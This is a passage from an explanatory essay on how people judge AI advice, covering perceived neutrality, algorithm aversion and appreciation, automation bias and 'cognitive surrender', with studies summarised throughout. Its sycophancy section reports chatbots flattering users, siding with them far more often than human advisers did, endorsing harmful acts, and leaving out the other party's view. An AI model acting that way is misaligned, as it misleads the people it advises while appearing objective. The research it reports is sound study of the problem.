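In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove this difference by telling some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. This made people less willing to buy the company's shoes in both cases, but the AI kept its lead of about 0.3 points. Participants still suspected the executive of worse motives than the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this suspicion to a deep-seated belief that humans are prone to self-interest. They may be right, but because participants never saw the two as equally selfish, the experiment can't confirm that motives explain the AI's lead.

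In the final experiment, 302 Americans judged whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company. Half were told that the AI or human would enforce labour standards the company had already adopted, and the other half that it would decide what the standards should be. On a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), the average answer was 46.9 for enforcing and 34.5 for deciding. On average, people leaned towards the human in both roles, though only slightly for enforcing rules.

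The two groups also gave different explanations. Among those who considered enforcement, 35% cited the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered decision-making. In the decision-making group, 52% said that moral questions call for something human, such as emotion or a grasp of complexity, compared with 33% in the enforcement group.

Most contested questions require someone to make a judgment rather than apply a rule. Nobody has given the siblings a rule about how many falls justify a care home. If the results carry over to chatbots, a lack of motive should count for less on these questions than it does in checking factories. But people can mistake a judgment for the application of a rule. A judge who reads "high risk" on a form may assume that the program has only applied a rule, when somebody chose the threshold. A similar inference may explain why people tend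 to be less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

People can use a machine that has no motives to serve their own. In Penn State's account of the credit card experiment, Sundar warned that the people who develop and run the machines could exploit users' trust in the machines to extract personal information. Readers may be alert to this when they can see that a person is involved. In the gun control studies, adding the journalist's name to the AI's byline removed the overall advantage. The researchers suggest that readers may have suspected the journalist of picking only the AI's facts that suited the story.

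### An even tone

Chatbots often write like an encyclopedia, in balanced sentences with no visible author whose past opinions a reader could look up. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) cites researchers who argue that people can't directly observe the quality of algorithmic advice, so they judge it by surface cues such as fluent language and a confident tone. This is plausible, but the paper is a conceptual essay with no experiment of its own.

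Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, offers a partial test of the explanation from tone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 804 people a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel, written in either a machine-like style or the style of a close friend. The style made no difference to whether people thought they were in the right, but it affected how moral they thought the chatbot was. The researchers didn't test whether an impersonal voice makes a one-sided answer look balanced, which the explanation requires.

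### Neutral but not trusted

People can see one source as less biased than another and still trust it less. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) reports an experiment on political news attributed to either a human journalist or a news bot. People viewed the human journalists more favourably and trusted them more, but saw the news bots as less biased.

The combination makes sense because bias is only one reason to distrust someone. The siblings wouldn't let a stranger on a bus decide their quarrel, because the stranger has no stake in it but also knows nothing about their mother or care homes. The brother may also trust an old friend who always takes his side. So a questionnaire about trust in AI doesn't measure perceived neutrality, and evidence that people distrust machines doesn't show that they think machines are partisan.

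A reputation for neutrality does not necessarily win an audience either. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) expected Americans to prefer AI news to news from the other party's outlets. They showed 2,011 people pairs of invented social media posts attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious source called "AI News", and randomly varied features such as the topic and the headline's slant. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

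| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the reader's own side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the opposing side | 40% | 42% |

AI News did no better than the opposing side's outlet, since neither small difference between them was statistically significant. This was true for divisive topics such as abortion, for calmer ones such as infrastructure, and even among people who trusted AI in general. CBS, which the researchers used as a neutral human source, did better than AI News. Zoizner and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of experiment can't easily identify why people make their choices. Some participants may have thought AI News was impartial but likely to get its facts wrong, and others may not have wanted impartial news.

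### When agreement looks objective

Cheng and colleagues mainly studied how often chatbots take the user's side and how that affects people, and the tone test was a small part of their study. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice, along with replies from newspaper columnists or Reddit users, and gave the requests to 11 models available in 2025. The human advisers endorsed what the person had done in 39% of cases. The models' rate was on average 47% higher, which appears to mean percentage points.

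The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose top comment blamed the writer, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. A third collection contained statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone. The models endorsed these acts 47% of the time.

The comparison with human advisers is weaker than it appears, because Cheng and colleagues counted only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected an action. For the median model, that was 885 of 3,027 answers. The rest may have been noncommittal or may have endorsed the action only implicitly.

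In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written one of four such Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. Those who read the agreeable reply rated how right they were about two points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. Those who used the agreeable version came away about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more, rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

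Some of the difference in these numbers may come from the effect of criticism, because the comparison was with a hostile chatbot rather than a neutral one. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science* under the same title. It covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

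In written comments, users described the flattering chatbot, which was told to side with them, as "objective", "fair" and offering "helpful guidance free from bias". Users of the critical chatbot, which was told to condemn them, mentioned objectivity about equally often. Users' impressions of objectivity are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot is neutral.

Agreement can feel like neutrality partly because people tend to assume that they see events as they really are, a tendency the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward called naive realism in 1996. An adviser who agrees with them seems to have drawn the obvious conclusion from the same facts, while one who disagrees can easily seem biased. The hostile media effect, in which partisans on opposing sides each see the same news coverage as biased against them, fits this pattern.

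The chatbot's omissions may matter as well. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict and their point of view less often than the critical one did. Suppose the brother had consulted a chatbot alone and described his mother's mornings in her kitchen but not her second fall. An agreeable answer would fit everything he had told the chatbot, and he might not notice that his sister's side was missing.

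The damage to people's decisions may be smaller than this suggests. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, in which AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts surveyed had not predicted this. The model flattered users and gave more considerations on their side than on the other, but its advice was informative enough to outweigh this sycophancy. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the shift away from initial leanings. Participants showed no preference for greater sycophancy, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues found. However, the two studies made different comparisons. Schwardmann looked at whether advice moved people away from their initial leanings, while Cheng and colleagues compared people who had used a flattering chatbot with people who had used a critical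 one.

### People who doubt it

Many people don't assume that machines are neutral. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 55% of American adults were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions.

They could have several reasons for this. People who know that a model learned from human writing may expect it to have picked up human prejudices. Those who associate Grok with its owner, Elon Musk, may suspect his motives. And anyone who has watched a chatbot change its answer after a mild objection has seen that the answer can depend on who is asking. Cheng and colleagues suggest that making sycophancy visible might reduce its appeal, much as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments prove insincere, but they leave this for future research.

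Telling people that a machine is unbiased can backfire. In the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, Cameron Piercy describes a hiring experiment in which job seekers preferred an experienced decision-maker to a new one. But when the researchers said that an algorithm had made 1,000 unbiased decisions, people didn't believe it, and their ratings of its fairness fell sharply. Piercy thinks some applicants doubt that a machine could understand what their internship was worth, and a record of unbiased decisions doesn't address that doubt.

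## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

A job applicant may doubt that an algorithm could judge an internship but let one choose the route to the interview. Researchers describe such reactions as algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, terms that sound like opposites. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's, even where the algorithm does at least as well. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is labeled as an algorithm's than when the same advice appears to come from a person.

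The same person can show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Suppose the sister guesses what a year in the care home would cost and then sees another estimate. She might move further towards it if she thinks it came from an algorithm than if she thinks it came from a neighbour, which is appreciation. If she were then offered money for accuracy and asked to bet on the algorithm or herself, she might choose herself even though the algorithm usually does better, which is aversion. The first test compares the algorithm with another adviser, and the second compares it with her own judgment. Experiments also differ in whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in whether researchers record a choice, a rating or how much weight people give the advice. These differences explain much of the apparent conflict between studies.

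### Losing faith after an error

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that statistical formulas did better than people. In 2000 a review of 136 studies put the average advantage at 10%. Yet people often stuck with human forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey proposed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that this is because people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes.

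In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They used facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. One group practised on 15 applicants and learned how far off their forecasts were. Another group saw the model's forecasts and results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

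People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen that it was more accurate than they were. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. On a five-point scale, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, made no significant difference to people's confidence in themselves.

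The result held when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice the model's. It also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so attachment to one's own judgment can't fully explain it. Differences in confidence can't fully explain it either, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human.

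As in the experiment with the camouflaged soldier, people lost trust in the machine after comparing its answers with the correct ones, a comparison the brother and sister can't make.

### A small say in the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers then looked for a way to keep people using the better forecasts. They asked 288 people to forecast high school students' scores on a maths test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

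The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and to 68% when they could move it by up to 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average. In another study, people who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more tolerant of errors afterwards.

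For forecasting this is good news, because people who were given a little control still got most of the model's accuracy. It is less comforting on a contested question. Chatbots let users adjust almost anything, so the brother might get the chatbot to add a one-month trial to its recommendation and then accept the move more readily, although the main judgment is still the chatbot's. Nobody in these experiments faced a choice like his, so this is only a possibility, but people who feel in control of a machine's answer may still be deferring to most of it.

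### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked how people treat an algorithm before they have seen it perform. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound too low. It was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had run calculations on their guesses. The average weight on advice, meaning the fraction of the distance people moved from their first guess toward the advice, was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people.

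The researchers found the same pattern when people forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). They also asked 119 academics, most of them reached through the mailing list of a society for research on judgment, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give the human advice more weight.

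Appreciation was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In an experiment with 403 people, 88% preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task from the aversion studies. Their results are consistent with those studies, in which people were also willing to bet on the model, or at least indifferent, until they saw it make mistakes. Other researchers had cited the aversion studies as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, a claim that doesn't appear in those studies.

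People can appreciate an algorithm and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, one group received a single random person's guess and another received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. Participants gave the person's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.34. Logg and colleagues argue that people should have moved halfway towards the single guess (a weight of 0.5) and all the way towards the algorithm's estimate (a weight of 1), since an average of 314 guesses is far more reliable than one. By that standard, participants gave the algorithm much too little weight.

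Expertise made people less open to advice, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Seventy U.S. national security professionals and 301 members of the public forecast events such as Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union. The professionals heavily discounted both kinds of advice, which made their forecasts less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

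### Tasks that seem objective

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on what they think the task requires. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, describe six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, 1.8% of people clicked on an online advertisement for financial advice when the adviser was human and 1.6% when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to perceived objectivity. They argue that people trust algorithms more on tasks that seem to involve measurable facts than on tasks that seem to involve intuition or personal opinion.

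The two experiments asked people to do different things, which may explain why the dating result looks like the reverse of what Logg and colleagues found. Their participants predicted how much a stranger would enjoy a date, which has a checkable answer, at least in principle, and didn't affect their own love lives. People who clicked on the dating advertisement were seeking help with their own. Clicks also measure interest in a service rather than belief in its answers, and some people may have passed over the algorithm because the idea seemed dull.

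Castelo and colleagues also showed that the description of a task can change how objective it seems. They told some participants that stock prices depend on numerical indicators and others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on an algorithm to forecast the same stock index was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap nearly disappeared when people had first read that algorithms can make art and recognise emotions. The researchers also made dating seem more objective. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports that an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice drew more clicks when it presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date.

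### Pooling the studies

By 2025 researchers had enough experiments to combine them. To do so they convert each result into an effect size, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the usual spread of people's answers. The common version, Cohen's d, is

d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation

A negative d means that people responded less favourably to the AI than to the human. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of −0.50 means that people rated the AI 0.75 points lower on average.

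*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), by Qin and colleagues, tries to reconcile the two findings by combining 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personalisation, meaning attention to someone's individual circumstances. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives examples, saying that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes the resistance to people's wish to see themselves as unique.

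In supplementary analyses, Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers and reported the four combinations separately. The last column gives the range in which they expect 80% of new results to fall.

| AI seen as more capable | Personalisation seen as necessary | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
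| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The ranges are wide enough that a new study could find mild aversion even when both conditions hold, so the framework predicts averages better than individual cases. The researchers also tried replacing perceived capability with a simpler idea, how much logical reasoning a task involves. Tasks that involved a lot of logic and little personalisation still produced slight aversion on average (d = −0.20). Looking logical may therefore not be enough to prevent aversion to a machine doing the task, unless people also think the machine does it better.

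Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, for attitudes than for behaviour, and in countries with low unemployment. It was also stronger in experiments that showed each participant only the AI or only the human. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

Two other meta-analyses from 2025 found less aversion overall. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21, which had shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years. The effect was also smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the resistance in earlier work may have come from artificial experiments. Responses were most negative to AI that has a body, contrary to Qin's result for robots. The results may differ because Qin's finding concerns the strength of appreciation,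 while Zehnle and colleagues looked at responses overall.

In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) found an average of −0.15 across 287 effect sizes, again shrinking over time. They also estimated how much each feature of a system or task changed people's acceptance with the others held constant. Acceptance rose by 0.48 when people saw the AI as more capable than humans. It fell by 0.34 when the AI carried out decisions itself instead of advising, and by 0.20 when the task required a moral judgment. Greater user involvement made no clear difference, which seems to conflict with the finding that people return to an algorithm when they have a little control over it. But Li and colleagues counted many kinds of involvement, such as supplying data and answering questions, and few of these let the user change the result.

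The three reviews probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. Qin's review was published later, but its newest articles date from 2022, so it offers little evidence about people who have since grown used to asking chatbots for advice. In a newer experiment, reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, which fits the downward trend.

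Some apparent aversion may also be a reasonable preference for a human who performs as well as the AI. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed a well-known set of experiments on medical AI. The original paper concluded that people always prefer a human, but the reanalysis found that this was true only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When the AI had the better record, people preferred the AI. Choosing a human doctor over an equally accurate machine counts as aversion under the usual definition, but the patient loses no accuracy and may value the human company.

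### When reducing aversion is the wrong aim

Much of this research treats aversion as a problem to solve. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce it and found an average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The researchers recommend further tests of two simple approaches: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

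If the algorithm forecasts better, people benefit from using it more. But describing a task as objective can raise reliance whether or not the description is true. If someone told the brother and sister that choosing a care home is a matter of data, they might find the chatbot's answer more appealing, but the chatbot would be no better at weighing their mother's safety against her independence. Knowing how many users were satisfied wouldn't help them much either, since other families may have wanted different things.

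### One question, two predictions

Qin and colleagues classified each task as a whole, but two people can see the same task differently. The sister may think the care-home question is mainly about how often people her mother's age fall again after two falls, and how much a home would reduce that risk. She may also think that a chatbot knows more about this than anyone in the family and that her mother's case is fairly typical. If so, both conditions hold, and the framework predicts that she will prefer the AI.

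The brother may think the question is about his mother in particular, including how she feels about strangers and what her kitchen means to her. He could agree that the chatbot has more information about falls and still want advice from someone who has met her. In that case, the framework predicts aversion. The siblings are asking the same chatbot the same question, but the prediction for each depends on what they think the question is about.

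A night-time curfew for teenagers is less personal, because few people expect a town to write a separate rule for each child. The prediction then depends mostly on how capable people think the AI is. A resident who thinks the decision is about how many crimes a curfew would prevent may expect an AI to make it better than the town council. Another resident may think the issue is how much freedom a town owes its teenagers, and doubt that an AI has any special ability to decide that. Personal circumstances could still matter to a parent whose son works late shifts.

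On contested questions, then, the people most willing to rely on AI may be those who have mistaken a value judgment for a calculation. The reviews can't test this, because they measure whether people prefer AI, not whether they have understood the question. Chatbots may also weaken the second condition. The brother can tell a chatbot about the mother's kitchen and get an answer that mentions it, so he might find the chatbot more personal than the tools in the older experiments.

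### Choosing an adviser together

Most of these experiments studied people deciding alone, but contested questions often involve at least two people who disagree. Across five studies, *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) found that consumers choosing between human and algorithmic recommenders were less averse to algorithms when they decided with someone else than when they decided alone. The researchers attributed the difference to a stronger preference for neutrality in joint decisions. Partners were also more likely to use an algorithm when their goals differed.

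The only factors in Qin's framework are capability and personalisation, but neutrality could also matter a great deal to the brother and sister. If they asked a family friend, each might worry that the friend was closer to the other. The chatbot avoids that problem, even if neither of them thinks it understands old age better than the friend does. They also have different goals, since she wants their mother to be safe and he wants her to stay at home. People in the study were most open to an algorithm when goals differed in this way.

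The study concerns consumer choices, and families may behave differently when more is at stake. Less aversion also doesn't necessarily mean that people preferred the algorithm, and people can choose an adviser without adopting its advice. The siblings could agree to consult the chatbot because it seems fair to both, and still keep their own opinions.

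## Automation bias

Whether the siblings choose a chatbot because it seems fair to both of them or use one reluctantly, they might not check what it tells them. Automation bias refers to the errors people make when they follow an automated aid instead of checking. An error of commission is acting on the aid's wrong advice. The siblings would make one if the chatbot gave the wrong fee for the care home and they budgeted around it without ringing the home. An error of omission is missing something because the aid didn't flag it. They would make one if their mother's blood pressure tablets were making her dizzy and nobody looked into it because the chatbot never mentioned medication.

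Neither error requires a preference for machines. A nurse may think her ward's alarm system is useless and still not look at a patient until the alarm sounds, because she has six other patients. Automation bias therefore differs from algorithm appreciation, and researchers test for it differently. They usually give participants other information that would reveal the aid's mistake and check whether the participants use it.

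### The flight simulator

The best-known early experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

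Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

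These students underrated the aid but still failed to check it. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but on average they estimated both figures at about 82% or slightly less. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. But students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which events people miss with it, since catching five more routine events wouldn't make up for missing an engine fire.

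### Looking without seeing

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that people doing several tasks at once pay less attention to those that usually need no intervention. For example, when someone has to monitor gauges with an automated aid while steering with a joystick, and the aid has been right for a while, checking the gauges mostly confirms what it has already reported. The person therefore attends more to the joystick, which still needs steady control.

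This explains errors of omission well. Errors of commission are harder to explain, because an instruction from the aid gives people a reason to look at the gauge. Parasuraman and Manzey pointed to experiments in which some people looked at the contradictory information and followed the aid anyway, apparently without taking in what they saw. In a 1998 study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared.

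Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices make automation bias errors, and that simple practice doesn't prevent them. Alberdi (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that people trust the machine too much and therefore need training, when several other mechanisms can produce the same error. For example, a nurse who waits for an alarm because she has too many patients may need a lighter workload more than training.

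The attention account fits chatbots less well. Someone who asks a chatbot about a care home isn't also operating a joystick, and has no gauge to check the answer against. Checking might mean calling the home or reading an inspection report, and a person could skip that without being distracted.

### Doctors and a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians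 Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations.

Three doctors who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Participants put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the drops there were about twice as large.

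In the trial, even trained doctors who were free to ignore the advice did worse when it was flawed than when it was good. Because no group worked without ChatGPT, the trial doesn't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, including people who worked alone. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The best-known puzzle of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first.

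Participants with access to a GPT-4o chatbot could consult it as much as they liked and enter any answer they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It gave a short explanation with each answer and sounded confident even when wrong.

In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, those with access to a chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate, 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was faulty, about 14 points less (15 in the researchers' summary). These averages include questions on which people never opened the chat.

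Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns cover only people who opened the chat on at least two questions.

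| Condition | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy throughout, and rewards with feedback raised it, but in every condition participants were much more accurate when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. When participants were paid for correct answers and told each time they were wrong, those who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers instead of 20%. This is a large improvement, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Among regular users, the accuracy gap narrowed only from about 50 points to 44.

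In these two experiments, the comparison with people working alone is less reliable, because regular users chose to open the chat and may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. For example, they reported enjoying effortful thinking less. The comparison between right and wrong answers from the chatbot is more reliable, because people received one or the other at random. Across the three experiments, the chatbot's accuracy mattered more for people who trusted AI and less for people who did well on a short intelligence test.

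### Is surrender different from automation bias?

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. They regard automation bias as a set of specific errors, and cognitive surrender as a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that the person adopts the AI's decision as their own without recognising that they have handed the decision over.

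Automation bias by definition requires an error, but people can also surrender to a correct answer. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender may be sensible when the AI is more accurate than the person using it. Surrender is close to deference, with the added claim that people hardly think about the answer and may not realise that they have deferred.

The experiments don't provide much evidence for that added claim. Shaw and Nave counted surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot, received a wrong answer and adopted it. This happened on 73.2% of the questions on which people consulted a faulty chatbot, and each case is also an ordinary error of commission. Some of these people may have thought about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at ten cents and opened the chat to check. The researchers had designed the chatbot's wrong answers to match common mistakes, so it would have confirmed theirs.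 People working alone in the first experiment got more than half the questions wrong. Those given a faulty chatbot scored lower still, which shows that it misled some of them but not which of them had stopped thinking.

The effect on accuracy isn't new either. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the same pattern in a simulated air traffic control task, where a correct aid made people more accurate than they were without one and an incorrect aid made them less accurate. Mosier and Skitka had already described automation bias in 1996 as using automated cues in place of a careful search for information, which is close to Shaw and Nave's definition of surrender. The range of questions has changed most. The aid in the flight simulator could only announce gauges and map points, while a chatbot will also give an opinion on whether someone's mother should leave her home.

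### Advice that fits a stereotype

Whether people follow advice can depend on whom it concerns. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had.

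In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The researchers took this as a lack of evidence for automation bias. But their test, unlike the one in the flight simulator, measures whether people follow a machine more than a person, which is closer to a test of algorithm appreciation. Participants could have relied too much on both the algorithm and the expert.

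The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this effect did not differ significantly between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

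The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from the public in other ways. The direct evidence of stereotyped adherence therefore comes from the second experiment, whose participants were not officials. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports a milder form of selectivity among front-line officials, though, who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgment.

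Selective adherence matters on value-laden questions because it lets people present their own views as the machine's. Suppose an official cites an algorithm's low score when she declines to renew a teacher's contract, but would have overruled the same score for a teacher she liked more. The record would show only that she followed the algorithm. Testing the algorithm might reveal no bias, because the bias lies in when the official chooses to follow it.

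Something similar could happen with the care home. If the chatbot recommends the move, the sister may accept its answer without further questions. If it had recommended that their mother stay at home, she might have asked what would happen after a fall at night. People can nearly always find a respectable reason to reject an answer to a value-laden question, so they can easily scrutinise only the answers they dislike. They may then sincerely believe they are following a neutral source.

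### Remedies and what they cost

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce it, including making people accountable for their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier and colleagues found no significant difference when they imposed accountability on pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Accountability could also make people defer more where following the system is the easiest decision to defend.

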